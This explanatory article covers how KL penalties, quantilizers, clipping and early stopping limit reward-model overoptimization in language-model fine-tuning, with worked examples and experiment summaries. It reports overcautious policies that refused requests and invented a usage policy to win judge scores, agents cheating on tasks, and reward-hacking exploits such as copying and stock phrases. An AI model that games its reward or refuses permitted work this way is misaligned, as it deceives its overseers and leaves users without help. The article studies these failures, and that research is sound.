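# What staying close to a reference model protects against in fine-tuning

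## Five ways to limit optimization, and the failures they are meant to stop

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developers then usually fine-tune it, training it further on far less data towards the behaviour they want. In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, a procedure gives each response a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, and for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over every possible response. The developers also keep a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before fine-tuning, so they can measure how far the policy has moved from it.

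No one can write down a formula for what designers want from a response (the true reward), so training maximizes a stand-in, the proxy reward. The proxy can come from an automatic checker, such as one that compares an answer with the known one or runs a program's tests, from another model acting as judge, or from a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. To build a reward model, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed people a prompt with four continuations and asked them to pick the best one (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). The reward model gave each continuation a number r, and they trained it to make exp(r) for the chosen continuation as large a share as possible of the sum of exp(r) over all four. They then trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, using r as the proxy reward.

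People have checked such a reward model only on the kinds of text they labelled, which at the start of training are the kinds the reference model writes. As the policy moves away from the reference model, it produces text unlike the labelled text, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Some of its scores will be too high and some too low. Training reinforces whatever scores high, so the policy learns to produce the text that is scored too high. An exploit is a response or behaviour that earns a high proxy reward and a low true reward, and overoptimization is a fall in true reward while proxy reward keeps rising. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the visible symptoms of overoptimization include repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but reaches badly wrong answers.

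Collecting fresh labels during training helps with this. Ziegler and colleagues had people judge the policy's output as it changed, and retrained the reward model on their judgments. This mattered for summarization but made little difference for simpler style tasks. It also complicated the software and made label quality hard to control.

Exploits also appear in released models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, reports how often AI agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. As of December 2026, the rates in its four newest reports ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These rates don't show which training methods made the difference.

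### KL divergence and the penalized objective

The practice of tying a fine-tuned sequence model to its starting point goes back to work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow rules of composition, such as staying in key, resolving large leaps and not repeating one note too often. They considered the rules an incomplete measure of a good tune, and argued that designers often cannot fully trust rewards they write by hand. So they kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalized the new one for diverging from it, a method they took from KL control, a branch of control theory. The share of notes in over-repeated stretches fell from 63.3% to almost nothing. A comparison network trained only on the rules drifted until the original network gave its notes an average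 log probability of −3.65, about what random choice among the 38 possible actions would get. The networks whose objective included the original network stayed above that level through three million training steps.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the same penalty to large language models. Its ingredient is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y, and ρ(y) for the probability that the reference model gives it. Then

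KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / ρ(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses. The fraction π(y)/ρ(y) is the density ratio, the factor by which fine-tuning has made a response more or less probable. KL divergence is the average of the log of that ratio over the policy's own responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At one nat, the policy's responses are on (geometric) average about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The sum itself is far too long to compute, so in practice developers sample responses from the policy and average the difference between the two log probabilities.

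This quantity is not a distance in the mathematical sense, as Lambert points out, though people often call it one. One reason is that its value depends on the order of the two distributions. In the order used here, the penalty is large when the policy often gives responses that the reference model rarely gives, and small when the policy drops a common response. For example, a policy that always gives a response the reference model gives 1% of the time has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. A policy that drops a response the reference model gives 70% of the time, and keeps the others in their old proportions, has a divergence of only 1.2 nats.

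The penalized objective is the average proxy reward minus a coefficient β times the KL divergence:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, ρ),

with the average E taken over the policy's responses. A large β holds the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it roam. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the term. It preserves variety in the output, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it did part of the task itself, because labelers judged only the style of a continuation and the designers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

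The policy that maximizes J has an exact form, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β · E[ log π(y) − log ρ(y) − r(y)/β ] = −β · E[ log ( π(y) / (ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ) ].

The product ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and let π°(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Substituting gives

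J(π) = −β · KL(π, π°) + β · log Z.

The last term does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So J is largest when π equals π°, which means the optimal policy is the reference probability times exp(r/β), renormalized.

This formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the evidence. Korbak (2024) developed this reading with Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley in *Aligning language models with human preferences*. The weakness is that an error in the proxy reward changes a response's probability just as a real difference in quality would. The reward enters through an exponential, while the reference probability enters only as a factor, so a response that is a thousand times less likely than another under the reference model needs only β · log 1000, about 6.9β, of extra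 proxy reward to become equally likely.

### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The ordinary answer has reference probability 0.70, and its proxy and true rewards are both 0. The good answer has reference probability 0.29, and both rewards are 1. The exploitative answer has reference probability 0.01, a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −1.

At β = 1, the weights before renormalizing are 0.70 for the ordinary answer, 0.29 × 2.72 = 0.79 for the good one, and 0.01 × 148 = 1.48 for the exploit. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.97, gives the probabilities in the table. The same calculation gives the other rows, except that the last one is the limit as the penalty disappears.

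| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.328 | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.368 | 0.094 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.265 | 0.499 | 2.76 | −0.23 | 1.67 |
| Towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.00 | −1.00 | 4.61 |

Proxy reward rises in every row, so a developer who watched only that column would see steady progress. True reward rises slightly, from 0.28 to 0.30, then falls to 0.27 and finally to −0.23. Even at the best setting, near β = 3.5, it reaches only about 0.305. The penalty cannot favour the good answer over the exploit, because it changes each answer's odds by an amount that depends only on proxy reward. Here, when the good answer's odds against the ordinary answer grow by some factor, the exploit's odds against the ordinary answer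 grow by the fifth power of that factor.

Training can stop well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores had a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's own samples, and they trained a summarizer of news articles with β = 0.1. At the optimum, one extra unit of reward would multiply a response's odds by exp(10), about 22,000. In a smaller test with a known reward, where they could estimate the optimum, a significant gap remained after two million samples, and longer training largely closed it. So the limited length of a training run, as well as the penalty, may help keep a policy near its reference model.

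### What each method limits

The KL penalty limits the policy's distance from the reference model, and Lambert describes it as the most popular form of control in this kind of fine-tuning as of 2026. Developers can fix the penalty's weight, β, or fix the distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they set a target divergence, 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, and raised or lowered β by up to 2% at a time to hold it. Ten nats is a loose limit, since it allows the policy to always give a kind of response that the reference model gives once in 22,000 samples. OpenAI's study of overoptimization measured whether the penalty gains anything over stopping training sooner.

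A quantilizer is an agent that ranks the reference model's responses by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction q. This also limits departure from the reference model, because no response can become more than 1/q times as probable as before, and the quantilizer's guarantee depends on that cap. With q = 0.3 in the example above, the top fraction contains the good answer and the exploit. The exploit's share is 0.01/0.30, or about 3%, true reward is 0.93, and the divergence is 1.2 nats. A KL penalty tuned to the same divergence would give the exploit about 39% and leave true reward just below zero. The example favors the quantilizer because the good answer is common and ranks directly below the exploit. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer would choose only the exploit.

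PPO clipping limits change since the last update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, collects a batch of responses and adjusts the policy several times on it. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its value at the start of that round. The comparison point therefore moves with the policy. Jaques and colleagues had already contrasted earlier methods that stay close to the previous iteration with their own, which stays close to a fixed model.

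Clamping limits the size of the reward signal. When a model acts as judge, it can supply a preference label as a probability, such as 0.98 that answer A is better than answer B. Clamping restricts this probability to a narrow range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, before the reward model trains on it. The reward model then learns small gaps between answers, so the optimizer has less reward to gain by favoring one answer over another.

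Early stopping means ending the training run before true reward is expected to fall. This is equivalent to a KL penalty in an idealized case where each update multiplies every response's probability by exp(ηr), with η a small step size, and then renormalizes. After k steps, the policy is proportional to the reference probability times exp(kηr), which is the optimum for β = 1/(kη). A run without any penalty would pass through the rows of the table from top to bottom, and choosing when to stop would be choosing β. Neural networks do not follow this path exactly, and the person deciding when to stop has to estimate a true reward that no one can compute.

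### The failures to test them against

Ordinary overoptimization, the kind in the table, is gradual, with many small errors in the proxy adding up as the policy moves away from the reference model. Rare, extreme exploits appear more suddenly. Suppose an exploit has a proxy reward of 15 and a reference probability of one in 100,000, so testing is unlikely to reveal it. Its probability stays negligible at β = 5 but reaches 96% at β = 1. How often a reward model makes errors of that size therefore matters as much as the average size of its errors.

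A limit on distance from the reference model does least to prevent exploits that the reference model already produces. Jaques and colleagues saw something like this when they tuned a network that wrote molecules as strings of letters. Their reward favoured valid, drug-like molecules that chemists could easily make, but they noticed that the network could earn it by writing the one-letter molecule N again and again, or a long chain of carbon atoms. They added penalties for strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data. The tuned network still wrote simpler molecules with more carbon than the original network did, and the average score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. This was partly because the original network already gave carbon a high probability.

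Ziegler and colleagues' summarization models learned to copy. Before fine-tuning, 10.4% of news summaries opened with the first three words of the article; afterwards, 77.6% did. Copied sentences are usually accurate and easy for a hurried labeler to check, so copying earned a high reward, and labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries for 84% of the articles. Whether this counts as an exploit is arguable, since 29 of the 30 news summaries the researchers checked were accurate. But they had not meant to teach the model to copy, and it learned to do so despite a KL penalty throughout training. A shift from 10.4% to 77.6% can require a KL divergence from the reference model of as little as 1.25 nats.

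The reference model may also imitate people inaccurately. Much of the appeal of staying close to it comes from the assumption that it behaves roughly as people do, or as some trusted group of them would. But a model trained on a finite sample of human behaviour will give some probability to acts that none of those people would commit, and a rule that measures distance from the model counts those acts as close to it. Jaques and colleagues had a related concern that the training data can contain biases, so they did not want to rely on data alone.

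Unstable updates are a failure of the training process more than of the reward. Each batch of responses gives a noisy estimate of how to change the policy, and that estimate is valid only for small steps. A step that is too large can ruin the policy in a few rounds. This collapse is usually easy to notice because the proxy reward falls along with the true reward.

Forgetting can happen even with a perfect reward. As the policy improves at the training task, it gets worse at things the reward does not cover, which may include older skills or behavior learned in earlier safety training. Lambert describes experiments in which this forgetting closely tracks the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and its starting point, so limiting that divergence might reduce forgetting even where it does not prevent exploits.

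### Preventing a failure and delaying it

A method prevents a failure if its bound holds no matter how long training runs or how capable the optimizer is. If the failure returns when more steps or more divergence are allowed, the method only delays it. Delay can be useful, particularly if developers use the time to examine what the policy is doing, but it doesn't guarantee that a longer run or a stronger optimizer will avoid the failure.

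In the three-answer example, a KL penalty with β = 5 prevents the collapse in true reward. Training to completion reaches the optimum of the penalized objective, where true reward is 0.30, and a more capable optimizer only gets there sooner. This protection depends on how wrong the proxy can be. If the exploit's proxy reward were 50 instead of 5, the exploit would have 99.5% of the probability under the same penalty. Even with the original rewards, a rule that let each round of updates change an answer's probability by at most a factor of 1.2 would only delay the collapse. The exploit could still go from 1% to 55% in 22 rounds.

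## KL penalties in OpenAI's overoptimization experiment

In the three-answer example, a good penalty coefficient is easy to find because the table lists the true reward. In real fine-tuning, the true reward would have to come from human judgments, and measuring a small change in average quality takes a great many of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided collecting these judgments by using a model in place of the human judges. This OpenAI experiment produced the first detailed curves of overoptimization in language models, and researchers were still copying its design in 2026.

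### A model in place of the human judges

Gao and colleagues took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. They treated its score as the true reward and called it the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. The policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, started as a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, and this starting model also served as the reference model. The researchers optimized the policy only against the proxy score and used the gold score to track whether the true reward improved.

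OpenAI's experiment used two optimization methods. The first was reinforcement learning with PPO, with no KL penalty except in the runs that tested the penalty. The second was best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without any training.

One prompt, tested with a 12-million-parameter proxy, was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice among 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice among both 100 and 1,000 responses was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are noisy like this, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

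The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, which points to a limit of the design. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao writes in a forum summary of the paper (leogao, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*) that most of the difficulty is plausibly in the second gap. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026) encountered this gap when they repeated the design with a much stronger gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Some of their policies earned high gold scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate.

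### Two fitted curves

For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the reference model follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. The chance that all n draws fall below the level u is uⁿ, so the density of the winner at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the density ratio, since u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The average of its logarithm over winning responses is log n + (n−1)·E[log u], and E[log u] works out at −1/n. Therefore

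KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

This comes to 3.2 nats for n = 64, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is, because best-of-n can do no more than always choose the better answer. The formula is close for long responses, where the same text rarely comes up twice.

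For small changes to a policy, KL grows roughly as the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of KL. With the starting policy's average score set to 0, two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here, β is a fitted number that sets how strongly the gold score bends downwards. It is not the penalty coefficient β from the previous section, and the reinforcement learning runs that produced the second curve had no KL penalty.

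Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd. For reinforcement learning, it is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

(One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is actually the point at which the score peaks.) Best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Neither curve levels off after that, so taken literally, both predict unlimited losses.

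Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. Their test of the reinforcement learning curve was weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen such data when they chose the form. The formula also has to be wrong near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes the infinite slope but made the extrapolations substantially worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in line with d.

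### What α and β measure

Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients as signs of two kinds of error in the proxy. The milder kind is noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 1 point above average in gold reward. This noise makes the proxy overstate progress, which appears as the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score. It cannot make the gold score fall, because a fixed share of each further gain in proxy score, half in this example, is also a gain in gold score.

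So something else must cause the fall, and they think it is mostly the reward model's extrapolation to unfamiliar text. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, for example, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. This kind of error accounts for most of β. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later measured the effect in a similar setup. It sorted a policy's responses by whether the reward model's training data made every token possible in its position. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which of two responses was better 75.9% of the time when every token met this condition, but only 58.1% of the time when some token did not, where chance would give 50%.

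Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while β fell smoothly as the size grew, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater KL distance from the initial policy. More comparison data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models barely beat chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times left it unchanged.

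The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a KL limit to hold against more capable optimizers. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought neither model could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They expect that the curves may not hold for models that can.

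### The penalty as a form of early stopping

To test the effect of a KL penalty, OpenAI trained the 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several penalty coefficients, and plotted the proxy and gold scores against KL divergence from the initial policy.

At any given KL, the penalized runs had a higher proxy score. This fits the theory, since the optimum of the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its divergence. But the gold curves for all the coefficients coincided, so the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model. A stronger penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve. A developer could have reached the same gold score in fewer steps by training without a penalty and stopping at that KL.

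Early stopping and the KL penalty produced different policies here, since their proxy scores differed, even though their gold scores were similar. This is unlike the idealized case in the previous section, where the two methods give exactly the same policy. A reader of the forum post noticed the difference and argued that the gold scores must also diverge when the proxy is good enough, because if the proxy were nearly a copy of the gold model, extra proxy reward at the same KL would have to be extra gold reward. leogao had no firm explanation but guessed that the penalized runs, which take many more steps to reach a given KL, exploit the proxy further during the extra steps.

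Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of a training run, such as its learning rate. In the forum discussion, they said they were less confident in it than in their other findings. They had not seen it with some settings, though they had seen it again in other environments. Lambert takes the opposite view in his textbook, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL. Even the runs without a penalty were somewhat restrained, because PPO slows the policy's movement away from its own recent versions.

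An experiment in which the KL penalty helps does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained with the penalty had a win rate of 40.2%, compared with 7.2% for one trained without it. But the penalized policy was 9.2 nats from the reference model, while the unpenalized one was 192.6 nats away. An unpenalized run stopped at 9 nats might have done just as well. Only a comparison at equal KL can show whether the penalty helped in itself or just by keeping the policy close to the reference model.

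If the equivalence holds, the penalty's one advantage over early stopping is that it keeps working when nobody is watching. With a strong enough coefficient, the policy settles before the peak and stays there however long training runs. But choosing that coefficient, like choosing when to stop, takes an estimate of true reward, which Gao and colleagues had only because they could look at the gold score. (A stopping rule with a proof behind it does exist, for small decision problems.)

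### Why nats are hard to compare

KL measures optimization in general to some extent, so it is natural to hope that one amount of KL would be safe everywhere. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* explains that if a procedure samples until it gets a response from some chosen set, its KL is minus the log of that set's probability, so rarer sets have a higher KL. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI's researchers could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true reward began to fall.

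Ten nats of KL represents a different amount of optimization in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. Best-of-n stays close to the reference model because its KL grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the result of the last one, and without a penalty KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods look much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning starts with a wider gap between the two scores and reaches a higher peak gold score.

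Even within one method, KL counts every change in the policy's outputs, including changes that have nothing to do with reward. Suppose a policy learns to open every response with a harmless phrase that the reference model uses once in 22,000 responses. This adds 10 nats of KL and may change neither the proxy reward nor the true one. Now suppose the policy changes its behaviour on only one prompt in 1,000, where it always gives a dangerous answer that the reference model would give once in 22,000 responses. Averaged over prompts, the KL is 0.01 nats. A limit on average KL that is loose enough to allow any useful learning would also allow this second policy.

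Dai and colleagues raise the related objection that a KL penalty takes no account of where the reward model is reliable. A penalty strong enough to keep the policy out of regions where the scores are meaningless may also keep it from good responses that the reward model could have judged correctly.

### Later tests of the curves

The early rise with the square root of KL now has a theoretical explanation. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n draws is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Picking it costs about log n nats, so the gain is about σ√(2·KL), a straight line in d. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that no method can beat this line in such a setting, and that the number of labels imposes a second ceiling:

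gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. Past roughly log(pM) nats, more divergence brings no further guaranteed gain and risks overoptimization. Labels raise that limit slowly, with each doubling of M adding about 0.7 nats. Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. As a way to set a KL budget in advance this is promising, but p is an idealized quantity that a developer would have to guess, and the bound does not say how fast the gold score falls when the budget is too large.

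Overoptimization also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. The best known of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), solves the formula for the optimal penalized policy for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log(π°(y)/ρ(y)) + β · log Z. Here β is the penalty coefficient, π° is the optimal policy, ρ is the reference model, and Z is a normalizing constant that is the same for every response to a given prompt. When people compare two responses to the same prompt, the log Z terms cancel. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to human preferences, using the log of the density ratio, scaled by β, as the reward.

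Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty coefficients and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. In all three methods, quality rose with KL and then fell. Many of the runs with weak penalties peaked in quality after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized most, and the largest hardly overoptimized under IPO. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so the results are stronger evidence that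 quality rises and then falls than that the curve has a logarithmic term.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model, and two labels rank the first and second in opposite orders. DPO's training loss is then at its minimum whenever the policy gives those two responses equal probability. A policy can therefore minimize the loss while giving each of them 1% and giving 98% to the third response, which nobody has judged.

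Fresh labels are the obvious remedy, and the curve for reinforcement learning gives an estimate of their value. Suppose developers use k reward models in succession, each covering a distance d/k, and that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. The total gold score is then

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The peak moves to k times the distance and becomes k times as high. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and point out that it cannot hold for arbitrarily large k.

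In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, for 200 steps using reward models for counselling and for story writing. The reward models' scores kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks graded by other models peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 on a six-point scale for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100 for writing. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The training loss included a KL term, which evidently did not prevent the decline. Baldo and colleagues did not vary this term, so the runs don't show how much it delayed the decline.

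Baldo and colleagues then retrained the counselling reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the exploits they had found. The original model had used roughly 30,000. When they trained a new policy with the retrained model, the benchmark score rose and fell as before, and most of the exploits were new. Changing the reward during training worked better. Every five steps, a second model identified bad habits in highly scored responses and wrote penalties against them. With these penalties, the counselling score peaked at 3.92, higher than it had ever reached with the original reward model alone, and was still 3.80 at step 200.

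## Early stopping with a guarantee, in small decision problems

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved that a developer without a gold score can still stop training in time if they know a limit on how far the proxy reward differs from the true one. The proof covers Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing from a finite number of actions, and collects a reward for each choice.

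### Policies as points in a polytope

The proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps t, and the discount factor γ, usually below 1, gives later steps less weight. A policy's expected total reward is then the sum of η(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions. Total reward can be a complicated function of the policy's probabilities, but it is always a linear function of the occupancy measure.

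The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, usually in many dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. On a face, some action has zero probability.

In this space, a reward function corresponds to the direction in which total reward rises fastest. Karwowski and colleagues measure the proxy's error by the angle θ between its direction and that of the true reward, ignoring any part of either reward that doesn't affect how policies compare. The two rewards rank all policies the same way when θ is 0°, while at 90° a step straight along the proxy's direction leaves the true reward unchanged.

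### Why true reward rises and then falls

Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. Until it reaches the boundary, it moves straight along the proxy's direction. If θ is below 90°, the true reward must rise too.

Eventually the path hits a face, because the probability of an action cannot go below zero. It then turns and follows the face in whichever available direction gains the most proxy reward, which can point away from the true reward. The path turns again at every further face, and Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases from one segment to the next. The path therefore turns further away from the proxy's own direction, and true reward becomes more likely to fall.

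The smallest example is a single choice among three actions, A, B and C. The occupancy measure is the probabilities of the three actions, and the polytope is a triangle. The proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and the true rewards are 0, 3 and 2, so θ is about 38°.

| Point on the path | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Path reaches the edge | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.60 | 2.40 |
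| End of training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Moving probability away from A raises both rewards. Once A has none left, the only way to gain more proxy reward is to move probability from B to C, which lowers the true reward.

### The stopping rule

Let φ be the angle between the next step and the proxy's direction. The developer knows only that the true reward lies within θ of the proxy. In the worst case it lies on the far side of the proxy from the step, at an angle of φ + θ. The step lowers the true reward if that angle is more than 90°, which is the same as saying that cos φ is less than sin θ. Since the proxy gain per unit of movement is cos φ times the size of the proxy reward, the rule is to stop at the first point where

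(proxy gain from the next step) / (distance moved in the polytope) < sin θ · ‖R₁‖.

Here ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, again without the parts that make no difference between policies. This is Corollary 1 of the paper. (The inequality in the printed pseudocode points the other way, so that version would carry on exactly when it ought to stop.)

In the example, ‖R₁‖ is 2.16 and the threshold is 1.34. Training continues along the first segment, which gains 2.16 of proxy reward per unit of movement, and stops at the edge because the second segment would gain only 0.71. The true reward there is 2.40.

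With a valid θ, the rule prevents overoptimization instead of delaying it. But a developer who believed that θ was only 15° would use a threshold of 0.56 and train to the end, losing 0.40 of true reward. Karwowski and colleagues warn that when the assumed θ is too small, the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule. Overestimating θ only ends training too soon, and so does using an optimizer whose gains do not shrink steadily.

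The drawback is that the rule is pessimistic. It selects the policy along the path whose true reward is highest in the worst case allowed by θ. It ends training as soon as one possible true reward would fall, even if almost every other one would rise.

### How much reward the rule gives up

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grid worlds, grids with a cliff along one side, branching trees, and random processes with up to 512 states. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true one. In 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting data points, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. That share depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real tasks. The fall was larger for proxies at a larger angle to the true reward, but its size did not vary significantly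 with the number of states.

Under the stopping rule, true reward did not fall in any run. The theorem predicts this when θ is known, and the researchers knew θ because they had made both rewards themselves. The theorem does not predict how much reward is lost by stopping early. The average loss ranged from 10% in the random processes to 44% on the cliff grids. The median loss in the random processes was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs with large losses raised the average. On the cliff grids the median was above 40%. Karwowski and colleagues call the size of these losses somewhat surprising, and recommend the method for cases where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

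A developer can recover some of the loss by gathering more information about the true reward when training stops. This reduces θ, and training resumes until it reaches the new threshold. Karwowski and colleagues proved that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward if the developer can keep gathering information until θ shrinks to zero.

### What the angle measures

In a forum discussion of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that the theory assumes a proxy that is roughly right everywhere, whereas in the classic disasters the proxy is good in one regime and worthless in another. His example is the bounty British officials offered for dead snakes. The number of dead snakes measured snake control well enough until people started farming snakes.

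One of the paper's authors replied that θ does count such cases, but as large angles. It gives every state and action equal weight, however rarely they occur, so two rewards can agree closely on ordinary behaviour and still be far apart. In the earlier example with an ordinary answer, a good one and an exploit, equal weighting gives an angle of 139° between proxy and true reward, which is too large for the rule to guarantee even the first step. Yet the two rewards are positively correlated on the reference model's own answers, because only 1% of those are the exploit. A developer who estimated θ from such answers would get a figure that was much too small, and underestimating θ is more dangerous than overestimating it.

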